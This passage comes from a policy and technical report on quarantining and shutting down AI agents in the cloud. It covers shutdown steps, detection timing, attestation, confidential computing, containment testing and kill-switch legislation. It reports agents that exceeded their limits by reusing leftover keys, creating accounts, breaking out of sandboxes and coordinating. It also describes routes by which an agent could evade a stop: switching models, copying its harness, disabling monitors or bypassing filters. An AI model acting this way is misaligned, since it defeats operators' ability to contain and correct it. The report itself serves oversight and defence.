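Anyone who can refuse a licence can use that power for reasons unrelated to safety. A government could shut down a foreign competitor's data centres, or demand information about a company's work in return for renewing its licence. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

As safeguards, Petrie and colleagues propose that the code be open source and that the device send nothing out without the owner's permission. Each update would also need signatures from a minimum number of authorised parties. If the rule required five signatures out of seven, four parties could not impose a restriction on their own. But any three could block an update, and if chips stop working without updates, those three could shut them all down by refusing to sign.

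To prevent this, the researchers suggest letting owners return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as only a limit on cluster size. This answers the worry about abuse well, but an owner who chose the basic rules could keep running a dangerous agent on a small cluster, whatever the authorities decided. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions another compromise, a licensing scheme in which the authority can see what is happening but has no veto, so it could not stop the chip either.

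The signing system is a single point of failure even if its operators never abuse it. A thief with the signing key could license any chip, and an outage could stop chips in legitimate use. Requiring several keys in different places makes theft harder, but an outage at a few of those places could then block renewals. Longer licences give staff more time to repair a fault but also let a dangerous agent run for longer. A cloud provider does not face this trade-off when it stops one of its own servers, because it needs nobody else's signature.

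## Quarantining and shutting down an agent

A cloud provider can stop one of its own servers without anyone's permission, but it usually has less drastic options. It can quarantine an agent, which means cutting it off from networks and credentials while keeping its state for investigation. In public debate, people call any of these options a "kill switch".

### Six steps, from slowing down to cutting power

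The steps below are listed roughly from least to most disruptive. Cloud providers do not appear to publish how fast they can carry them out, so the times are estimates for a company that has prepared.

| Step | Who can trigger it | How fast it acts | What else stops | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Deployer, cloud provider or model's host | Under a second | Nothing, if the limit covers one agent | Yes, at once |
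| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Seconds to minutes, or longer if a key works until it expires | Other programs that share the credentials | Yes, by issuing new ones |
| Cut the network | Deployer or cloud provider | Milliseconds if automatic, seconds if manual | Other work on the same machine that needs a connection | Yes, but interrupted transfers may have to start again |
| Freeze and preserve the state | Whoever runs the hypervisor | Under a second to freeze, seconds to minutes to save the memory | Everything in that virtual machine | Yes, but outside connections will probably have timed out |
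| Stop the model | The model's host, or the customer if it runs its own | Seconds for one customer's key, minutes or longer for a whole model | Anything else that uses the key or the model | Yes |
| Power off the machine | The cloud provider | Seconds for a server, minutes or longer for a building | All work on the server or in the building | The machine can restart, but the contents of its memory are lost |

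Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example starts trying stolen passwords on the code host, and the deployer can't tell whether it is dangerous or confused. Slowing it down gives the deployer time to find out. A proxy could limit the agent to one request every ten seconds and hold anything irreversible until a person approves it. This doesn't help much if the agent needs only one more permitted request to do serious damage.

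Revoking the agent's key to the code host ends its access there, sometimes after a delay. Some services check a key with its issuer at every use, so they stop accepting a revoked key almost immediately. Others accept a signed token until it expires, so if tokens last an hour, the agent could keep its access for up to an hour.

Revocation also works only for keys that somebody knows about. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), gives this as the reason revocation might fail. OpenAI had this problem in July, when its agents found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage.

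Cutting an agent's network access works regardless of which keys it holds. If the agent may be trying to escape, the provider should do this first, because otherwise the agent can use its remaining keys while staff cancel the others. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the operator also has to close existing ones. NVIDIA designed Sentry to quarantine an agent this way from the network card.

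The hypervisor freezes a virtual machine by no longer giving it processor time. Saving the machine's memory takes longer. At 1 gigabyte per second, a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory takes 16 seconds, and a large server with 2 terabytes takes about 33 minutes. The saved memory may contain programs, prompts and keys that are not in the logs. It is also a working copy of the agent, so investigators should resume it only on a machine without network access.

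On a bare-metal server, the provider has no hypervisor of its own, so it can't freeze the machine. The provider can cut the network and leave the server running while the customer copies the memory. Turning off the power first would destroy the evidence in memory.

The model's host can refuse requests that use the deployer's key, which leaves other customers unaffected, or withdraw the model from everyone. Some products offer finer choices, such as the "Agent Kill Switch" sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports. It also blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft claims that an agent can't evade the switch, but this presumably applies only to access that MuleSoft's software controls.

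How easily the power can be cut depends on who is trying to cut it. A cloud provider can switch off a server through its management processor, even when the building is running on its own generators. If a government orders the electricity company to disconnect the building, the data centre may keep running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent cases in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly, and that the realistic route is a court order to the company that runs the system. Vermeer's remark that cutting power to a building could be trivially easy therefore seems right mainly for the building's own operator.

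### How many actions an agent can take before it stops

Suppose an agent takes ten actions a second, for example by running a program it has written. If a person needs 15 minutes to respond to an alert, the agent can take 9,000 actions in that time. If an automatic system cuts the network in 10 milliseconds, the agent can take at most one.

The automatic system looks far better when both calculations start at the alert, but this leaves out the time the agent was acting before the problem was detected.

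| Time to detect | Time to respond | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 milliseconds | About 10 |
| 5 minutes | 10 milliseconds | About 3,000 |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 12,000 |
| 3 days | 10 milliseconds | About 2.6 million |
| 3 days | 1 hour | About 2.6 million |

The last row uses the times from AISI's incident, although its agents did not act at this constant rate. Detection took nearly 99 per cent of the total time, and an instant automatic shutdown would have saved only the final hour. In a case like this, a provider would gain much more from better detection than from a faster shutdown.

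Response time matters more when detection is quick. An agent taking ten actions a second could take 18,000 actions within OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dealing with a severe alert.

Slowing an agent down reduces the damage it can do during both detection and response. In a 15-minute response, an agent limited to one action every ten seconds can take 90 actions, compared with 9,000 at ten per second. A deployer could apply such a limit from the start to actions that an agent should rarely need, such as deleting records or creating accounts.

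The number of actions an agent takes is only a rough guide to the harm it does. Reading 9,000 public web pages may do no damage, while a single command can delete a company's database. No response can be fast enough to stop that command unless the system first holds it for approval.

### False alarms

Suppose a cloud provider hosts a million agent sessions a day and ten of them are dangerous. Its detector catches 99 per cent of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day, it will flag about ten dangerous sessions and 1,000 harmless ones.

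Only about 1 per cent of the alerts are therefore real, even though the detector classifies more than 99.8 per cent of sessions correctly. If a person needs 15 minutes to examine each alert, the provider has about 250 hours of work a day, which requires more than 30 people working eight-hour shifts.

Real detectors may do much worse. Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, trying each one ten times, according to Axios. The monitoring missed 20 of them all ten times and caught only eight all ten times. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results don't give a detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour, but they suggest that 99 per cent is optimistic for an agent that is trying to hide. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since patched.

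A provider can still automate its response if it starts with steps that are narrow and easy to reverse. If 1,000 sessions set off false alarms, freezing them for 15 minutes would interrupt one in every thousand of that day's sessions. Powering off the server behind each alarm could stop up to 100,000 sessions, a tenth of the day's total, if each server held 100.

Even a short freeze can do damage if an agent is halfway through moving records between two systems. Deployers should tell the provider in advance which tasks are dangerous to interrupt and who can take over if the agent stops.

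A second check that kept 95 per cent of the real alerts and only 1 per cent of the false ones would leave about nine real alerts and ten false ones, few enough for people to examine carefully. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two AI models reading the same log may well misjudge the same sessions, so the second check should use different evidence, such as network traffic.

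A provider can cut off an agent without waiting for further review if the agent attempts one of a few actions that no ordinary coding agent needs, such as reading another customer's secrets or switching off its own monitoring. A fixed rule against these actions should produce very few false alarms, but it will miss an agent that does harm through permitted actions.

The balance of true and false alarms is different in tests of dangerous abilities. In AISI's exercise, 10 of 122 runs went wrong. The hypothetical detector would, on average, have flagged all ten and raised about one false alarm in every nine such exercises. A laboratory can therefore shut down tests automatically where a cloud provider should freeze the session and check first.

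An attacker could also set off false alarms, for example by planting text that makes a competitor's agent look dangerous. If one alert could shut down a whole account, attackers could easily use the emergency system to stop a business from operating.

### What one provider cannot stop

Shutting down an agent's model does little to stop the agent if its harness switches to another model. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* advises businesses to design their systems so that work continues if a vendor has to go offline. A harness built this way may treat an emergency stop like any other outage and send the next request to another model. When the host of the stopped model refuses a request, it could label the refusal a safety stop, so that a harness designed to recognize the label halts instead of switching. If the agent has taken over the harness, somebody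 has to stop the machine that runs the harness.

Copies of the agent are a larger problem. A harness with its instructions and memory might take up only 10 megabytes, which a connection capped at 10 megabits per second could carry in eight seconds. The agent does not need to copy the model, because the new harness can call the same host over the internet. If the copies share a key, the host can stop them all by refusing that key. Otherwise, the host has to recognise the copies by their behaviour or accounts.

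Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. In their own, less extreme scenario, a mid-sized company licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals. It creates new credentials under the company's billing account and feeds the company false logs.

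The developer in this scenario has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. The data centre's operator could shut the system down, but it might be unwilling or hard to reach, and a court order would take time. The scenario is invented, though OpenAI's agents also created accounts and entry points in July. The scenario gives providers a good reason to keep their own traffic records, because the customer's logs may be worthless.

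According to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, Helen Toner, who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks emergency shutdowns at different layers would help with some problems but notes that some AI systems run on computers outside US jurisdiction. This limit on national control is especially relevant to open-weight models, which anyone can run in another country.

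A shutdown also cannot take back work that has already left the system. *Quest for 'magic AI kill switch'* (The National, 2026) describes a Houthi weapons group in Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket. The group hid its purpose by splitting the work across sessions, and it built a simulation toolkit that works offline. Anthropic found that the group had test-fired a guided rocket, but found no evidence of a working weapon in the field. People directed the AI in this case, but the same limit applies to passwords or software that an agent has sent out by itself.

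### RAND's study of global shutdown

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options the US could carry out alone and at short notice if a catastrophically dangerous AI had spread around the world, and found none likely to be reliable.

The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so computers inside might survive while the public lost electricity. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

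The second is to shut down the internet by interfering with the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, or by disconnecting equipment. This could slow the AI's spread, but the internet has too many alternative routes to shut down completely. The shutdown would also disconnect hospitals, banks and governments. The third is to release another AI to hunt the first. Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that people could lose control of that AI as well.

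Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which is far beyond anything seen in the 2026 incidents. He also deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing up a network or cutting power to a data centre. His results are therefore little help in judging whether a cloud provider can stop an agent on one server, but they show how much harder it is to stop an agent once it has spread. He concludes that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most.

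Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the second case, he argues, society has to rely on earlier investment in resilience that limits what an AI can attack.

### The dispute over a mandatory kill switch

Advocates of a mandatory kill switch often begin with the example of factories, where workers can stop a dangerous machine with an emergency button. AI has no equivalent, according to *An AI 'Kill Switch'* by the campaign group ControlAI. If one developer noticed a serious problem in another company's system, it could take hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. The Hugging Face case supports this concern, since the company did not learn whose agents had attacked it until four days after it made the attack public.

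ControlAI wants governments to have kill switches too, so that a regulator could stop systems at several companies at once. The German broadcaster DW reports that the sponsors of one pending US bill also want the government to be able to order a shutdown. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the bill, calls the 2026 incidents "warning shots".

In an essay on 23 November 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which drivers keep as a last resort while relying on the main brakes and steering, Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* reports. His priority is for companies to build systems that control outcomes "regardless of what’s running inside them". He says an agent should have no more permissions than the person operating it, and often far fewer. He also calls for continuous monitoring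 and for developers to stress-test their controls.

In TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026), Garman compares AI models to water that finds any crack in a foundation. Tighter network rules and narrower credentials would have prevented several of the incidents, which supports his point. AWS also has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells such controls and would have to carry out some of the shutdown orders. But Garman does not reject the emergency brake, and he wants the engineering to continue alongside the policy debate. His brake comparison even gives the advocates some support, because most countries require cars to have an emergency brake.

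CSET's *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) discusses how to choose the right intervention. It explains that each level of the technology, from chips to networks, allows both narrow and broad interventions. An operator can block one address or many, and disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broader action may cause more collateral damage.

CSET does not rule out broad action. Blocking an account or an address might stop a person misusing a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may require several broader measures at once. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, how to contact them, and how to confirm that it worked. Answering these questions for the first time during an emergency could easily take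 longer than the shutdown.

In 2026, the US government used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Anthropic had no way to separate American users from everyone else, so it disabled the models for all of them. This went much further than the order's wording required. Blocking only foreign nationals would have required reliable information about users' nationality, which Anthropic did not have ready.

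Such a shutdown would affect some businesses more than others. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says large companies can afford to invest in a range of models, while smaller ones are more likely to depend on the same few. He still thinks a kill switch would set a minimum emergency standard for developers.

*Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar column by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, goes further than Garman or CSET. It argues that emergency shutdown powers would not have prevented Anthropic's test incidents, and that revoking access to particular systems would have been more useful. The column is right about those incidents, because nobody knew at the time that there was anything to stop.

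The Hugging Face breach is a better example for advocates of a mandatory switch, because OpenAI's staff had warnings and could have stopped the tests. But they already had the means, so the switch would have helped only if the law also required them to use it after a serious alert.

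## Checking that containment is switched on and works

A provider has to know that its emergency cut-off and everyday limits work before relying on them. A control can be off without anyone noticing, like the missing network block in Irregular's test environment, or it can be on and still fail, as OpenAI's package server did.

Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which software and settings are running on it, can show that a containment control is on, but finding out whether the control works requires testing.

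### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Suppose a deployer wants evidence that the provider's network card is running the approved traffic filter before the coding agent from the earlier example starts work. The check could go as follows:

1. When the manufacturer makes the card's security chip, it stores a private key inside that software cannot read out. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
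2. As the card starts up, each piece of software calculates the hash of the next piece before running it. The chip adds each hash to a running value: new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece). After the firmware, operating system and filter have loaded, one value represents all three. Software that loads later can add to this value but cannot set it back.
3. The deployer sends the card a new random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the final value. Without the random number, a compromised card could send an old report from a day when it was running the right filter.
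4. The deployer checks the signature and the random number, then compares the value with a list of approved ones. If anything is wrong, the agent does not start.

This can work on hardware already in use, unlike chip licensing. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some controls need only a software update because they can use existing features such as secure boot, which blocks unapproved software from starting.

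In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested their own attestation system by tampering with it. They changed a line of the attested program in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. The checks caught every change. This is good evidence that the checks detect such changes, but the trials did not include an attack on the hardware.

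The list of approved values must be kept up to date. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the strength of the evidence depends partly on how current the list is. Every security patch changes a program's hash, and if the old value stays on the list, a server running the unpatched version, with its known flaw, still passes the check.

The chip also has to measure the filter's rules along with the filter program. If it measures only the program, a filter with strict rules and one that lets everything through produce identical reports. The deployer should ask for a new report whenever the rules change.

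Attestation mostly describes a machine as it was at start-up, but an agent then installs packages and writes programs. *INTCC* (2026) describes this gap for interactive work in general, where users take new actions after the hardware has signed its report. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system that would attest whether an agent's observed actions fit its permitted job. AEGIS would also compare agents running on the same cluster, which might help reveal coordination like that on OpenAI's message board.

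A signed attestation cannot show what an agent intends. *AI Identity* (2026) calls this the fundamental limitation of attestation, because protected hardware runs whatever code it receives. The limitation matters less for containment, which does not depend on the agent's intentions being good.

### Whose signature it is

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) says that the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to deceive a customer. This protects the customer if the two are separate companies. But for AWS's Nitro Enclaves, the certificates lead back to AWS, which also operates the machines. Jin and colleagues used Nitro Enclaves and state that they trust AWS to measure the code correctly.

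Other clouds have a similar weakness. *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential computing in public clouds, found that most services still make customers rely on the provider itself for attestation.

A deployer who trusts the provider can still use such reports to catch mistakes, such as a server running an outdated filter. A regulator checking the provider's honesty should give them much less weight and ask for either reports that trace back to another company's hardware or an inspection by outsiders.

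### Hiding the agent from the provider

A trusted execution environment offers both attestation and secrecy, which cloud companies sell together as "confidential computing". In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain. The hypervisor can still start and stop the machine, but if it reads the memory it gets only encrypted data. Intel and AMD both build this encryption into server processors.

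A model also needs protection on the GPU. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) explains that a confidential virtual machine protects the processor's memory but leaves the GPU's memory exposed to the hypervisor. Confidential GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100 in its protected mode, keep the hypervisor out of that memory. The virtual machine and the GPU check each other's attestation and then encrypt the data that passes between them.

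In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed AWS, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none offered attested inference to customers who call its hosted models. Ansari attributes this gap to the companies' product decisions, since the hardware already exists, and expects integration to take two to three years.

The secrecy is a problem for containment because it shuts out a provider trying to watch an agent just as well as one trying to spy on a customer. If the provider froze the machine after an incident, it could not read the saved memory without the customer's help.

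A deployer with bad intentions might choose confidential computing for this reason. But hospitals and banks also have good reasons to choose it, and forbidding it for agents would expose their data to anyone who broke into the cloud provider.

### An agreed monitor inside the protected area

Researchers have proposed a way around this conflict. The provider and the customer agree on a monitoring program whose code both can read. The program runs inside the protected area with the agent, and attestation proves to the provider that it is there. The monitor reads everything the agent does but sends the provider only alerts.

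Jin and colleagues built a similar system, but to reassure an agent's users rather than its cloud provider. A public program containing a safety filter starts first, and the hardware measures it. The developer then loads a private agent into that program, which controls everything going into and out of the agent. Each reply comes with a signed report showing that the filter ran, and the agent's instructions stay secret.

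Responses took 25 to 38 per cent longer than on an ordinary server. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as a small server that could run the same agent unprotected. More seriously, the proof shows only that the filter ran. One of the filters caught 54 per cent of unsafe content in the researchers' tests, and a dishonest developer could study its public code to get around it. They warn against presenting the result as proof of safety.

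They also warn that an agent that can run commands inside the protected area might bypass the filter, so they suggest loading only prompts there. A coding agent has to run commands, so it needs a stronger separation from the monitor.

Omega, a research system by Bodea and colleagues, uses a feature of AMD processors that divides a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels. A small trusted monitor runs at the highest level. Below it, a supervising program intercepts each of the agent's tool calls and messages, checks them against a policy and keeps a log designed to reveal tampering. The agents and the model run at the lowest level, so an agent that takes over its own sandbox still can't change the supervising program.

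Omega puts many agents in one virtual machine because starting a separate confidential machine for each takes about 18 seconds and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 such machines per server. It does not defend against physical attacks or side channels, such as timing memory accesses. The policy comes from the customer's side, so a cloud provider would have to add minimum rules and confirm that the attested version contains them.

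The provider should also enforce a limit from outside the protected area. For example, its network card can cut the connection if the monitor's signed reports stop arriving, so an agent that disables the monitor also loses its network access.

### An acceptance test

The tester should check containment before the first agent starts and again after any change to the model, harness or network rules. Because the design document may be out of date, the tester first exports the rules in force from the provider's systems and compares them with the coding agent's policy. The tester also lists every credential the sandbox can obtain and what each one permits.

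Next, the tester runs harmless probes. In one, an ordinary script in the sandbox tries to contact a server that the tester owns and that is not on the list. The tester first checks that the server answers from elsewhere, since a server that is down looks the same as a blocked connection. The test passes only if the filter blocks the attempt, the log records it and the alert reaches the right person. In other probes, the tester attempts forbidden actions at permitted destinations, such as uploading an empty file to the package server. The tester repeats the probes with administrator rights inside the sandbox, since the limits should hold even then. The tester also confirms that permitted work goes through, because staff will be tempted to loosen rules that block it.

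Probes check only for problems the tester thought of, so people from outside the company should also look for flaws. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber security agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate advanced agents. The agencies recommend independent outside evaluators and attack exercises by people and AI systems before a control goes into use, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. AI systems should take part only where an action outside the permitted scope could not harm critical systems. A cloud provider could meet that condition with a dedicated server, a separate account and no other customers nearby.

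The published results should give the testers' level of access, the time they spent, the limits they tested, and how many of those limits failed and remain unrepaired. The method behind a successful attack should go privately to those who can fix the flaw, including other companies that use the same component.

A shutdown drill measures how long it takes to stop an agent. A harmless program in the sandbox sends a signal every second to the tester's server and starts a second copy of itself on another machine. The tester then triggers an alert at 02:00 without warning the staff on duty. If the first copy's last signal arrives at 02:06 and the second's at 02:21, the shutdown took 21 minutes. Afterwards the tester tries the program's credentials, which should no longer work. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop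 in May warned that isolating a single machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services, a problem that a drill with only one copy would miss.

Finally, someone who took no part in the drill uses only the logs to work out what the program did, when, and with which credentials. Their account should match the tester's own record, including blocked requests. Rerunning an agent is a poor substitute for good logs because, as the workshop participants noted, AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions. Logs also help operators limit a shutdown, since Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that operators who cannot determine the scope of an incident may suspend far more than necessary.

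In the two-cloud arrangement, this exercise needs records from both companies, timestamped by synchronized clocks. Ansari notes that Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' output, so their own services can detect later changes. The signatures don't let an outside investigator verify where a command came from.

The joint practices apply a similar standard after an incident. Before restarting agents, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network rules and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also confirm, for example by replaying the incident, that the improved controls would have caught it (National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* has the full list). A replay might have kept OpenAI's agents from reaching the internet again so soon after the company resumed its cyber tests in July.

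### How many trials are enough

Let p be the chance that containment fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a given failure rate at 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

With 300 trials and no failures, p is just under 0.01, so the result supports a failure rate below about 1 per cent but no lower limit. For small rates, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The last column below uses the earlier example of a provider with a million agent sessions a day.

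| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 10 |

At ten minutes each, 300,000 trials need 50,000 hours of machine time, or 50 hours on 1,000 machines. A large provider can run that many automated tests, but not that many tests led by people. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent. The tester can repair the flaw and start a new count, but can't simply drop the failed trial.

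Rare failures are easy to miss. Anthropic's six break-ins among 141,006 test runs come to about one in 23,500. At that rate, 300 trials would have almost a 99 per cent chance of showing no break-ins.

All six of those runs took place in one misconfigured environment, so they were not independent tests of its settings. An open connection is open in every trial, so probing one machine 300 times reveals little more about its settings than probing it once. To learn about a whole fleet, the tester should probe 300 machines chosen at random. Repeated runs on one machine are useful for measuring how often an agent's varying behaviour gets past a correctly configured boundary.

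The report should also define what counts as a trial, such as one command or one request. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites research by the security company BeyondTrust in which coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in response to about 132,000 requests. That is nearly ten commands per request, so a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 commands would mean roughly 1 failure in 10,000 requests.

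The result holds only for the models and tasks in the test. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in a far larger share of its runs than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a test with one model could badly mislead a customer who runs the other. The calculation also doesn't cover an agent that deliberately searches for a flaw, because such an agent can exploit a flaw every time once it has found it.

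### What existing cloud audits cover

Cloud providers already undergo regular audits, such as those for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Auditors check that a company assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews whether those controls work. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers.

SOC 2 is an independent accountant's report on controls that a company has described. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period of months. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. It uses NIST's catalogue of security controls and requires continued monitoring after approval.

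These audits provide useful evidence about the provider's responsibilities, such as staff access, software updates and incident response. They do not normally test whether a customer's agent can escape its sandbox, or how long the provider needs to stop one agent and all its copies. They also mostly do not cover the customer's network rules.

The Atlantic Council argues that cloud policy should favour criteria that verifiably improve security over rules about where data centres are. An acceptance test fits that description, and a SOC 2 Type 2 report might be the easiest place to add one. If a provider listed quarterly shutdown drills among its controls, the auditor could check that they took place and what the results were.

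### NIST's work on agents

NIST has published a lot about agents in 2026, but no standard that a provider can pass or fail. In January its AI centre, then called CAISI, asked for evidence on how to measure agents' security and limit their access (NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*).

The joint practices of October define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the operator's controls. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, which may help investigators sort out causes. An acceptance test should still include such cases, because a boundary has to hold whoever prompted the agent. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the practices call for monitoring the model,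 harness, host and network but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. He has a commercial interest in the matter, but the July incident, in which agents used leftover keys, supports his objection.

NIST has begun to cover agent identity separately, publishing ten principles on 27 October after more than 600 responses to an earlier paper. Under these principles, each agent has its own identity, minimal and temporary access, and a record it cannot alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST admits that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. Demonstrations and a practical guide are still to come.

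Another report in November set out plans to update NIST's guidance on incident response and possibly on logs. A working group will discuss monitoring and containment. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that the plans have no deadlines. For now, providers and their customers have to agree on their own test criteria, including the number of trials and the longest acceptable shutdown time.

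## What existing law and pending bills require

No law in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union appears to require a cloud provider to be able to isolate or stop a customer's AI agent. Existing laws mostly require developers to manage the risks of their models and cloud companies to protect their own systems. Several US bills would go further, but they focus on whoever runs the model, and an agent's commands often run elsewhere.

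| Instrument | Whom it binds | What they must build or do | Who can order a shutdown | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control order, June 2026 | Anthropic | Keep foreign nationals from certain models | Commerce Department, by restricting access | $1 million and 20 years in prison for deliberate violations of export law | Temporary |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Large companies that operate an advanced model and offer it to others | The ability to stop the model or cut off users | Homeland Security | $20 million a day | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
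| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Sellers of advanced models | A kill switch | The company itself | Press reports mention none | A senator blocked fast-track passage on 16 September 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Federal agencies and contractors | Safeguards to find, monitor and cut off agents | Each organisation, for its own systems | The sponsors' summary lists none | Announced September 2026 |
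| FRONTIER Act (US) | AI developers | Audits and risk assessments | Commerce secretary | Civil or criminal penalties | Introduced July 2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Nobody | None | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary |
| SB 1047, computing-cluster section (California) | Operators of very large clusters | Customer checks and the ability to shut down a customer's resources | Nobody directly; a court could issue an injunction | $10 million for related violations | Vetoed September 2024 |
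| Customer-identification rule (US) | Cloud providers with foreign customers | Identity checks | Commerce Department could restrict accounts | Fines and prison under emergency economic powers | Proposed January 2024; apparently never final |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Cloud providers, data centres and others | Security measures and incident reports | A minister, in some national security cases | £17 million or 4% of turnover; more for defying a minister | Introduced November 2025; government refused the shutdown amendments |
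| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Developers of the most capable models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Cloud providers, data centres and others | Security measures and incident reports | National authorities can issue binding instructions | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover | In force through national laws |

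### An export order that worked as a shutdown

The US government caused an AI shutdown in 2026 through export controls, although it had no shutdown law. In June, the Commerce Department issued controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it disabled the models for everyone.

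Export law regulates who receives a technology. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even when that person is in the United States, so an order about foreign nationals can affect users inside the country. But export law did not require Anthropic to be able to check users' nationality or to cut off some users and not others.

These powers would be hard to use against an agent that had escaped. If an American company's agent attacks another American company from a server in Virginia, a foreigner may not have received anything. MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* reports that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" invoked an export law. It also notes that AI companies have no legal duty to keep the ability to switch off their models.

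### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July to create that duty. A draft of the bill dated 13 July would give the new powers to the Department of Homeland Security, which would act through its cyber security agency, CISA.

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties if it meets three tests:

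1. It operates such a system, or operates another system that incorporates it.
2. It makes the technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Personal, academic and non-commercial services are exempt. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a risky account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. An all-or-nothing switch like the one Anthropic resorted to in June would not be enough alone, because a company would also have to be able to suspend a single account.

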